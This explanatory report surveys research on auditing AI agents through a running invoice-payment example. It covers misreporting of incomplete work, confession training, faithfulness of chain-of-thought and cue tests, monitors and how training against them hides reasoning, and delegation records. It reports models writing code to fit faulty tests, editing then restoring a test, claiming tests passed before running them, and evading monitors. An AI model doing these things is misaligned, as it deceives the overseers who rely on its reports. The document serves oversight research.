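Part of this correlation may come from the way the measures work. A log with few types of action will get a score that puts it far from both the plan and the report, whatever the agent wrote. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but this doesn't rule out the problem. The categories are also very broad. Opening an invoice and opening a delivery note both count as reading, so the method wouldn't have detected that the payment agent had skipped the delivery notes.

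Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model check each claim against the log, and it rated 35.3% of them unsupported. They draw no conclusion from this figure because the model failed their check on 99 claims they had coded by hand. It marked 67% of those claims as supported, while they marked only 36%. They rejected, for example, the claim "All tests pass" from a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

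### Asking the agent to be honest

Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term "insecure reporting" for models' tendency to hide flaws that undermine an otherwise successful account of their work. They measured it in eight scenarios and found that adding "Be honest in your response" to the prompt substantially increased disclosure in most of them.

It worked less well in a scenario that *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) later adapted for a new experiment. The model receives a log in which an agent ran a narrow query and got results, then ran a broader query whose results never arrived. The user asks a question that only the broader query can answer. In the payment example, the agent would have a list of this month's overdue invoices but still be waiting for the full list when the manager asked for the total debt.

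The right answer is that the data isn't available yet. GPT-5.5 gave that answer in none of 200 reports, with or without the honesty instruction. The instruction reduced the share of answers that ignored the problem from 59% to 2%, but the model still answered from the old data, with a caveat. When Huang and colleagues asked it directly whether any results were missing, it identified the missing query every time.

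A specific question can therefore reveal something a model leaves out of its report. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found an even larger difference on programming tasks with a faulty test. No correct solution could pass the test, so a model could pass only by cheating. The three Claude models that Ghosh tested always did this by writing code to fit the faulty case. When Ghosh asked for a final report, including anything the user should know, the models disclosed all 55 cheats. Before that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52, mostly because they had written no visible text.

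But asking doesn't always work. Smyth and colleagues asked agents about the scope of their reviews and often received false answers. One possible reason for the difference from Ghosh's results is that a special case a model writes remains in its context, whereas an agent may not detect that it skipped a file. Ghosh's tasks were also short, with a single function to write.

### A field for unresolved items

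Rocchia tested whether requiring the model to add a structured record to its answer would do better than a plain request. The record had a section where the model could list unresolved items or declare that there were none. A second version had only a list of findings. Rocchia gave both versions to GPT-5.6 Sol with 100 synthetic logs, each missing the results of a query, and published the protocol before collecting the model's answers.

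When the form included a section for unresolved items, 29 of the 100 records disclosed the missing query, compared with 5 when it did not. A second run gave 30 and 6. But in 71 records from the first run and 70 from the second, the model stated that nothing was open. This may be worse than omitting the information, because a program reading the form would take the statement as confirmation that the work was complete.

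In the second run, Rocchia also compared the records with the ordinary prose answers they accompanied. All 30 records that disclosed the missing query came with prose that also mentioned it. In the 70 cases where the prose didn't mention it, the record didn't either. The form made the problem easier to find when it was disclosed, but didn't reveal anything the prose had left out.

The prose answers under each condition were as follows:

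| Request added to the log | Ignored the missing data | Answered with a caveat | Said it couldn't answer yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Form with findings only | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| Form with unresolved items | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The last column is unreliable. A model sorted the answers, and Rocchia had decided beforehand to make no claim about the prose if a human checker agreed with the model less than 80% of the time in any category. For answers in the last column, the two agreed in 11 of 15 cases (73%), so Rocchia makes no claim about whether the form changed the answers. They agreed much more often on whether an answer mentioned the problem at all (46 of 48 cases).

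The experiment also used only one model and one scenario. Rocchia, an independent researcher, designed the form and was the only human rater. The form with the unresolved section was about nine times as long as the other, so the extra length or detail may have produced some of the improvement.

A firm could have the harness fill in part of the form instead of relying on the model. If a tool call has no result in the trace, the harness can list the call as open and reject a declaration that nothing is open. This would catch the missing query but not invoice 2292, which would still require the comparison of invoices and payments described earlier.

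### Training models to confess

Prompts may have limited effect if training has taught a model to look successful. Smyth and colleagues suggest that models learn this when graders reward a convincing summary without checking the work behind it. They note that OpenAI blamed such graders for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. But the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

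Joglekar and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding the model's answer and its honesty separately. The model first writes its answer, which a grader scores in the usual way. It then writes a confession, a separate account of whether it did what it was supposed to do. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting what it did. With a single combined reward, admitting it could lower the total.

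This removes one reason to lie, but the judge still has to recognise an honest confession. If the judge can't see that an invoice is unpaid, it may reward the model for saying it has nothing to confess. The model also can't confess a mistake it doesn't know about. The payment agent could have confessed that it left out invoice 2292 and hadn't opened the delivery notes, but not that the invoice was genuine, which it didn't know.

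The most useful measure here is the false-negative rate, the share of runs with a real problem in which the model doesn't confess it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the confession work as having low false-negative rates but gives no figure. A firm would need one, because if its agents misreported 400 runs a year, a 5% rate would leave 20 unconfessed and a 20% rate would leave 80.

In January 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It further analyses the effect of the training and makes a preliminary comparison with monitoring a model's reasoning. Barak, Wu and colleagues describe the post as more informal and speculative than the original paper.

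*Split Personality Training* instead proposes making the honest reporter a small add-on to the model that stays off during ordinary work, so training it can't change how the model does its tasks. Confession training adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything else, so it could in theory make the model worse at its tasks.

### Checking reports automatically

An independent check doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to find the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the earlier part of the trace. Their four categories guide the search, and the detector gives evidence for each judgement. They compared it with a baseline in which the same model could search the trace but was given only a short request to find unfaithful claims.

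The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages that Yang and colleagues published.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| False alarms on 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The score for unfaithful claims matters more to a reviewer, and FaithDetector's was 88.91%. FaithDetector missed about one in eight unfaithful claims, while the baseline missed two in five.

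This is a good result, but Yang and colleagues designed both the detector and the annotation rules, and they acknowledge that the two may share errors. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the categories and how much from the more structured procedure. Yang and colleagues warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector could teach the agent to evade the detector instead of reporting honestly.

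Fixed rules are cheaper to run and more predictable than a model, but they miss problems that depend on meaning. Ghosh logged every tool call in a signed record that the agent could not reach, then tried both methods on the 55 cheats. The rules looked for signs such as edited tests or test values copied into the solution, and they caught 27. A model reading the full record caught all 55. The rules missed code that fitted the faulty test without copying its values, such as a line that returned zero whenever one input was zero. Both methods flagged 5 of 202 honest solutions.

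The signed record did reveal some events that the final files and reports didn't. In three runs, Sonnet edited a test to make it pass, ran it, and then restored the original. In 5 of 40 other runs, before running any tests, it wrote a report saying they had passed. The tests then failed, and Sonnet corrected all five reports before finishing. An operating system counter also recorded a network connection that the model judging the transcript had missed.

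A reviewer who ignores the report can also misread the record. An early trial with a small model used rules based only on the agent's actions. The rules labelled nine runs as falsely "done" because the agent had edited a test, but the agent had disclosed the edit in all nine reports. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record rather than be replaced by it.

Adding "This session is recorded." to Sonnet's instructions reduced the number of tasks it cheated on from 22 of 60 to 6. A plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced it to 1, so the risk of being caught may not explain the drop. Ghosh tested these sentences on only one model, and all the main results come from one company's models on one kind of task.

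### Reports that are easier to check

Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success name what the agent worked on, the conditions under which it checked the result, the record that supports the claim, and anything still unverified. The payment agent's message could have been:

"The bank accepted transfers for 11 of the 12 overdue invoices. I left out invoice 2292 because I'm 90% sure it's a duplicate of 2291. I haven't opened the delivery notes."

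This is only slightly longer than an ordinary summary, and the manager would have known what to check.

They also suggest scoring reports separately from the work itself. An evaluator could write three reports on the same completed run, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same score for the task, but the accurate report should get the highest score for reporting. The test includes a cautious report because rewarding agents for avoiding false claims could teach them to make as few claims as possible. "I processed some invoices" would have been true in this case, but it wouldn't have helped the manager. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether either proposal improves agents' reports or the decisions people make from them.

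## Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

The assumption entry for the duplicate invoices listed "same supplier and same amount" as its basis. A reviewer can easily confirm that both invoices came from one supplier and were for €4,800, but it is much harder to confirm that this is why the agent dropped invoice 2292. Suppose the accounts system also held a note from the finance director saying that cash was short that month, and the agent read it before comparing the invoices. The note might have made the agent more inclined to find a duplicate. The trace would show that the agent read the note and later gave the matching supplier and amount as its reason, but not which of the two led to the decision.

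An explanation is unfaithful if it omits or misstates what influenced the decision. This can happen even when every statement in it is true, as in this example, and without any intent to mislead. Most research on the problem concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. A harness may be able to store this reasoning separately from the visible answer and from any explanation the agent gives later.

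### Planting a cue

Researchers can't directly observe what moved a model, but they can change its input and see whether the answer changes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the standard version of this test:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and save its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
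3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue pointed to.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

The disclosure rate is the number of acknowledged cues divided by the number of cases kept at step 3. For example, a firm could test its payment agent on 200 pairs of similar invoices, with and without the note about cash. Suppose that for 50 pairs, the agent pays both invoices in full without the note but drops one when the note is added, and that it mentions the note in 20 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 20/50, or 40%. In the other 30 cases, a reviewer would find a sensible reason about suppliers and amounts but no mention of the note that changed the decision.

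Some of those 50 changes could be due to chance. If a second run without the note also dropped an invoice from 10 of the pairs, the note probably accounts for only about 40 changes, and the disclosure rate is closer to 50%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models followed patterns in the position of the right answers, or suggestions from supposed experts, without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

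Young then tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also depended on the type of cue and how Young judged the reasoning. The first method in this table asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The second accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

| Cue | Claude's judgement | Keywords, then panel |
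|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data labels this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model that mentions the professor but attributes its answer to its own analysis passes the keyword test but may fail the other test. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% by Claude's judgement, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which cue was used and how acknowledgement was judged.

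Which text the firm keeps also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a cue had changed the answer. In 55.4%, the model acknowledged the cue in its reasoning but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. A firm that stored only the agent's visible answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

### Cues that arrive through tools

The cues in these tests were part of the question. An agent is also influenced by emails, files and search results, as the payment agent would have been by the finance director's note. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared these two sources of influence in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in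 the result of a tool call. They then looked for answers that matched the preference and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as an email thread, than when a summary stated it.

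This is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since each preference had only two sides. The researchers also wrote the tool call in advance, so the models didn't choose it. But coincidence doesn't easily explain the difference between the two routes, and the tool route matters more for an agent.

Gema and colleagues tested whether telling the agent to name its sources would help. The instruction narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because undisclosed influence from the user's message increased. A firm that adds a "sources" field to its logs shouldn't assume that the entries are complete.

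Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, asked seven models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing comment, for example that one airline had drawn criticism over its labour practices. Such comments reversed between 31% and 53% of choices, depending on the model. Another model, which knew exactly which comment to look for, found its influence in the reasoning only 16% of the time. When the user told the choosing model to act on the comment and hide that it had done so, detection rose to 62%, because the instruction tended to appear in the reasoning.

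By contrast, in programming tasks where the model could choose its own software library, the monitor detected 93% of the switches that casual remarks had caused. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may score differently, and the monitor saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning. Still, the range from 16% to 93% for the same group of models suggests that a firm needs to measure disclosure on its own tasks.

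### Reasoning that does the work

A model may need its written reasoning to reach a decision, much as a person needs paper for long division. Or it may decide first and add an explanation afterward. The written steps are more likely to be informative if the model can't do the task without them.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task that depends on written reasoning. An agent has to archive files without touching any that are locked. As it works, it receives notices that a particular file's lock has changed. The notices don't include whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history. When an agent based on Qwen3-8B did the task without written reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With written reasoning, the figure was between 1.4% and 2.3%.

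A row of dots as long as the reasoning didn't produce the same improvement, so the extra length alone didn't explain it. Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on the substituted text, even though that text contradicted its actual history.

Reasoning can drive an action and still be wrong, but the error may be visible. In one test, the agent moved a newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases, and in all 21 its reasoning had concluded that the file was unlocked. A reviewer who read the reasoning would have found the mistake. However, the test used small models on an artificial task, and comparing two invoices requires much less reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty, which gives some reason to doubt that the payment agent needed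 to write anything before it dropped invoice 2292.

Duzan and Stickland directly tested how detection changes when a model needs to write out its reasoning. They split some of their comments into chains of facts, so that a model had to connect several companies to tell which airline the criticism was about. Detection rose from 12% to 51%. Most models had to write out their reasoning once the chains reached 6 links, but Claude Sonnet and Opus didn't need to until 15. More capable models may therefore make more decisions without writing down any reasoning.

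An agent's decision may not follow from the reasoning it writes out. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Wang studied agents playing poker in a simulator that supplied a reference action for every decision. The agents almost always carried out the decision they had announced, with mismatches in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for a DeepSeek model. Their announced decisions matched their reasoning less reliably. When Haiku misapplied a rule it had stated, it nearly always erred on the side of caution.

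Wang got those low mismatch rates by having the agents put each decision in a marked field. Extracting the decision from ordinary prose gave apparent mismatch rates of 22% to 26%, mostly because the extraction was unreliable. This is a good reason to log the decision separately from the argument for it.

Explanations an agent gives afterwards are weaker evidence. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into three models' reasoning as though the models had written it. For example, they asked a model for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century and inserted the thought that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The models included the expected name more than 99% of the time without such insertions, but only between 7% and 44% of the time with them.

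The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. For mild reasons like this one, the models gave the inserted reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of their explanations. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the rates were 1%, 5% and 18%. The models usually gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover different fields. Hao and colleagues describe asking this after every run with an insertion, even when the model had named Einstein, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

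An agent may also have lost its reasoning by the time someone asks. Mouseli and Moayedi note that the standard chat formats for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning from the prompt. If the payment agent worked this way, it would answer the manager's question three weeks later with a new guess based on the messages that remained.

### Rewarding a tidy record

A developer might reward an agent during training for reasoning only from relevant factors. The agent can earn this reward by ignoring irrelevant factors, or by using them but leaving them out of what it writes. A grader that sees only the text can't tell which the agent did.

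Suppose the note about cash influences 100 decisions and the agent mentions it in 60. The developer then penalises every mention, and after more training the agent mentions the note in 10. The problem appears to have shrunk by five-sixths, but the note may still influence all 100 decisions, and the reviewer now sees it mentioned in 50 fewer of them.

Baker and colleagues (2025) studied models that cheated at programming tasks. According to Duzan and Stickland, a monitor that read the models' reasoning caught more cheating than one that watched only their actions, but training the models against this monitor taught them to obscure their reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study found a related problem when training rewarded only the final answer. According to Young, the models learned to exploit the cues but acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

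An ordinary instruction can have a similar effect without any training. In the flight-booking experiment, Duzan and Stickland told the models to base their analysis on practical factors such as price and timing, as a developer might to reduce bias. Detection fell from 16% to 5%, but the comments changed almost as many choices as before.

None of these experiments rewarded lists of assumptions, but doing so would create much the same incentive. The agent would have a reason to omit awkward entries if short lists scored higher, or to pad the lists if long ones did. A developer who wants to use the lists as evidence should not reward the agent for how they look. It is less risky to reward entries that an independent check has confirmed, though the agent could still learn to list only what the check covers.

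### What developers report

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text.

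These findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It still monitors Astra's reasoning, but concludes that auditors need other techniques as well. If a firm upgraded from Sol to Astra, a fall in the number of admissions could mean that the agent behaved better, that its reasoning left more out, or both.

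Other developers have been cautious too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which acknowledges that the company had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well. But a complete, readable argument for dropping invoice 2292 could still omit the note about cash. The researchers also say their method doesn't replace tests on models that try to evade monitoring.

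### How much an imperfect record is worth

Researchers disagree about what these findings imply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that most safety work doesn't need the chain of thought to be completely faithful. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad, and its experiments suggest that the scratchpad might contain enough information to monitor a model in practice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the cue test itself, arguing that a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a list of steps, so failing to mention a cue doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false.

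The opposing concern is that readers will trust the reasoning too much. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did so.

Mayne and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They asked 18 models to make decisions about cases such as heart patients and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

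(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they reduce errors by 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider would lack.

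However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The two sides are partly discussing different evidence. An admission in the reasoning is usually worth investigating, however many other influences the reasoning omits. The value of silence depends heavily on the disclosure rate. Suppose an improper influence decides one in ten of an agent's choices, and a reviewer finds no sign of it in the reasoning for one choice. If a monitor would detect 93% of such influences, as in the programming tests, the chance that this choice was affected drops from 10% to less than 1%. At 16%, as in the everyday choices, it drops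 only to about 8.5%. (Both figures assume no false alarms.)

Even a good monitor may gain less than expected from reading a model's reasoning. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers tailored to the user's preferences. Given the conversation, the answer and the reasoning, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Including the reasoning raised the AUROC by at most 0.019 when the preference came from the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

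A reviewer could reasonably use the payment agent's reasoning to find leads. A line such as "cash is short, so I'll be strict about duplicates" would justify checking the other dropped invoices immediately, but a claim that the agent considered only supplier and amount wouldn't be enough reason to skip that check.

### Checking a stated reason

The easiest check is to compare the stated reason with the agent's other decisions. If the agent drops invoices because the supplier and amount match those on another invoice, it should have done so in earlier runs too. A reviewer can search the log for matching pairs, and if the agent paid both invoices in a pair, the stated rule was at least incomplete. This check requires no new runs, but the log may contain few comparable cases, and the agent's instructions may have changed from one case to the next.

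A counterfactual rerun changes one factor and repeats the decision in a test copy of the accounts. To test both possible influences on invoice 2292, the firm could run each combination 100 times. These results are invented:

| Amounts match | Note about cash | Runs that dropped the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | No | 12 |
| No | Yes | 35 |
| No | No | 2 |

Removing the note cuts the number from 40 to 12, while changing the amount cuts it only to 35, so the note mattered more, although the agent gave the amount as its reason. Testing combinations also helps when either factor alone would be enough, because removing just one would then change nothing and wrongly suggest that it didn't matter.

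Each additional factor doubles the number of combinations, so testing five factors at 100 runs per combination would take 3,200 runs. The reruns can test only factors that someone suspects and, like any replay, can't prove what happened in run 318.

A firm that can edit an agent's reasoning can substitute different reasoning, as Mouseli and Moayedi did, and see whether the decision changes. If the agent drops the invoice whatever the inserted reasoning concludes, the written argument probably didn't determine the decision. Most firms can't run this test on a commercial model that returns only a summary of its reasoning.

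Repeating the run unchanged is simpler and shows whether the reasons are stable. If the agent drops the invoice ten times and gives four different reasons, a reviewer shouldn't rely much on any of them. Agreement is less informative, because the agent could omit the note from all ten explanations. Different models can also give the same misleading explanation. In the car example, Mayne and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5 behave much as GPT-5.2 did.

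A model's internal activity could in principle reveal influences that its stated reasons omit. Hao and colleagues found that internal activity associated with deception and with flattering the user was strong while models gave their substitute explanations. This is suggestive, but activity that accompanies an explanation doesn't identify the real reason for the decision.

Mouseli and Moayedi measured what a model would answer if asked whether a file was locked, and compared this with its next action. When the model didn't write out its reasoning, its answer and its action depended on different parts of the prompt, and giving it an accurate table of the locks didn't ensure a safe action. An auditor could therefore establish what a model would say about a file and still be wrong about why the model moved it. A firm that rents its model from a provider normally can't use such methods.

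## Tracing who was responsible

Even if the firm knew why the agent dropped invoice 2292, it would still have to decide who is accountable for the missed payment. A log with a single field for the "actor" or "owner" of an action makes this harder, because the name in that field could answer any of four questions.

| Question | Answer in the invoice case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which component carried out the act? | The second agent made the eleven transfers. The first agent left invoice 2292 off the list | The trace |
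| What caused the failure? | Mainly the first agent's unchecked assumption that the two invoices were duplicates | The trace and reruns |
| Who had authority? | The manager could approve payments. Perhaps nobody had authorised the agent to leave one out | The firm's rules and the approval record |
| Who should answer for it? | The firm, to the supplier. Within the firm, possibly whoever designed the approval step | Contracts, law and moral judgement |

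Naming the second agent in the log would be accurate but of little use, since that agent paid every invoice it received. The log could instead name the manager, who had authority but didn't cause the mistake and couldn't see it.

A firm can also be legally responsible for an act it never authorized. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a firm can be bound by an act that a reasonable outsider would think its agent had permission to perform. They consider it uncertain how this doctrine will apply to AI agents. They also discuss Air Canada, which argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had given. The ruling treated the chatbot as part of the airline's own infrastructure and held the airline responsible, so even a perfect log showing that the chatbot had made the mistake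 wouldn't have changed the outcome.

### The responsibility chain

A responsibility chain is the recorded sequence of people, agents, tools and services through which someone requested, approved and executed an action. For the transfer that paid invoice 2291, it might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting person | The accounts manager, with the exact request | Nobody can compare the result with what the manager wanted |
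| First agent | Its identifier, and a fingerprint of its model, instructions and tools | The firm may investigate a version that wasn't running |
| Delegated scope | Read supplier accounts and prepare payments of up to €10,000 each, until 18:00 | Nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its limits |
| Second agent | Its identifier and version, with permission to pay only the invoices on the list | The second agent may get the blame for the list |
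| Tool | "Make transfer", with its version | A fault in the tool looks like the agent's mistake |
| Approval | A-17, from the manager, for one particular list | An old approval could appear to cover a new payment |
| Executing account | The bank login for automated payments | The firm can't match its log to the bank's |

The log needs separate fields for the person who requested an action and the account that carried it out. If the second agent logged in as the manager, the bank's records would show that the manager made the transfers. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that firms that use ordinary login protocols unchanged for agents tend to end up with this kind of impersonation, or with permanent keys that grant broad access. If several agents shared a permanent key, the bank's log couldn't show which of them had made a payment.

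Invoice 2292 has no such chain, because there was no transfer. To trace the omission, a reviewer has to start from the payment list and work back to the first agent's assumption about duplicates.

### Authenticated delegation

The bank can't simply take an agent's word that it represents the manager. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which would let the bank verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the necessary permission. Their design extends OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets people give one online service access to their data on another, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the person is. For the payment agent, it would work roughly like this:

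1. The manager signs in with an identity provider and gets a token, a signed digital statement of who the manager is.
2. The manager registers the agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. The manager signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
4. The bank checks the tokens before it accepts a transfer.

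An agent can also pass its limits on to another agent. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of that authorisation, such as read-only access to two columns of a transactions table. The user or the first agent approves it, and it goes into the log.

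In the invoice case, the second agent might have replied that it could pay only the eleven invoices on the list. That reply would have been correct, but if the first agent had approved it, the manager would still not have heard about invoice 2292.

South and colleagues recommend that developers mainly restrict which data and tools an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce such limits reliably and limits on tasks are harder to state precisely. This is sensible advice for preventing unauthorised transfers, but the first agent made its mistake using only records it was allowed to read. A delegation token can prove that the agent had permission to pay invoices, but not that it paid the right ones.

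Longer chains of delegation are also harder to trace. *AI Identity* reports that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the authorisation back to the person who first gave it.

### A draft for connecting intent to execution

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, try to connect the moment of authorisation to what happened before and after it. They propose four types of record:

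| Record | Contents | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | The manager's request, and the summary the manager approved |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The first agent's hand-over to the second |
| Authorisation transition | Permissions that someone granted, narrowed or withdrew, or that expired | Approval A-17, which allowed the payments |
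| Action | What happened at the point where the action took effect | A transfer, as the bank received it |

The user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. The records share an identifier for the run, and each points to an earlier event, so a reviewer could start from a transfer and follow the pointers back to the manager's request.

The draft's sample records show, probably unintentionally, how useful this could be. The samples illustrate separate record types but carry the same run identifier. If they are read as a single run, an agent uses permission to write to a calendar at 10:00, two minutes before the user grants it. At 10:01 the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, though no sample shows that the agent had that permission itself. Simple code could flag both problems by comparing times and permissions.

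Kuehlewind and Birkholz give no sample of an interaction record, which would contain the text shown to the manager. They name a separate proposal as the main candidate for its format. They acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion between everyone who keeps the records.

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. This is version 00, from May 2026, which is intended to be informational and isn't a standard. Its field names are placeholders, and several of the specifications it depends on are only proposals. It expires on 19 November 2026 unless a new version replaces it sooner.

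### Measuring a broken chain

Nian and colleagues define **attribution completeness** as the share of relevant actions for which a reviewer can recover the whole chain, from the component that executed the action back to the person who started it. The reviewer has to stop at the first gap in the chain.

Suppose each of the eleven transfers passed from the manager to the first agent, the second agent, the transfer tool and the bank's service. The harness recorded the last three of these, but not who had started the second agent. The first agent also took three relevant actions: it looked up the invoices, asked for approval and handed over the list.

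| Actions | Number | Parties in the full chain | Parties recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| First agent's actions | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only the first agent's three actions have a complete chain, so attribution completeness is 3/14, or about 0.21. The average recovered depth is (11 × 3 + 3 × 2)/14, or about 2.8 parties, compared with 4.4 if nothing were missing.

Having the manager's name elsewhere in the log would not help, because nothing would connect it to the transfers. But recording which agent started the second one would repair all eleven chains and raise the score to 1.

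The score would cover invoice 2292 only if the firm counted leaving an invoice off the list as a relevant action. A single chain can also be too simple. Nian and colleagues note that when several components produce an outcome together, the reviewer needs to recover a network of influences.

### What an approval record should keep

An entry such as "A-17, approved by the accounts manager, 10:33:11" establishes that the manager clicked a button. To judge what that click meant, a reviewer needs to know what the manager saw, how long the manager had and what else the manager could have done. A fuller record might look like this:

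| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approver | The accounts manager, who may approve payment runs |
| Shown on screen | The number of payments (11) and their total, with a saved copy of the screen |
| Available on request | The list of payments, which the manager didn't open. No list of excluded invoices |
| Covered by the approval | The payment list, identified by its hash |
| Time | Request appeared at 10:33:02, approved at 10:33:11 |
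| Workload | The manager's fourteenth approval request that morning |
| Options | Approve, or cancel the whole run |

The saved copy has to show the screen as the manager saw it. If the harness stored only the data behind the screen, a reviewer might assume the manager had seen all twelve invoices. The hash is also necessary because someone could change the list between the approval and the first transfer.

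There was little on the screen to read, so taking nine seconds doesn't necessarily mean the manager was careless. A longer time wouldn't prove that the manager was careful, since the request could have sat open during a meeting. The manager's workload is also relevant. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start granting them without a proper review. They suggest fixed rules for routine actions and approval requests only for unusual or sensitive ones.

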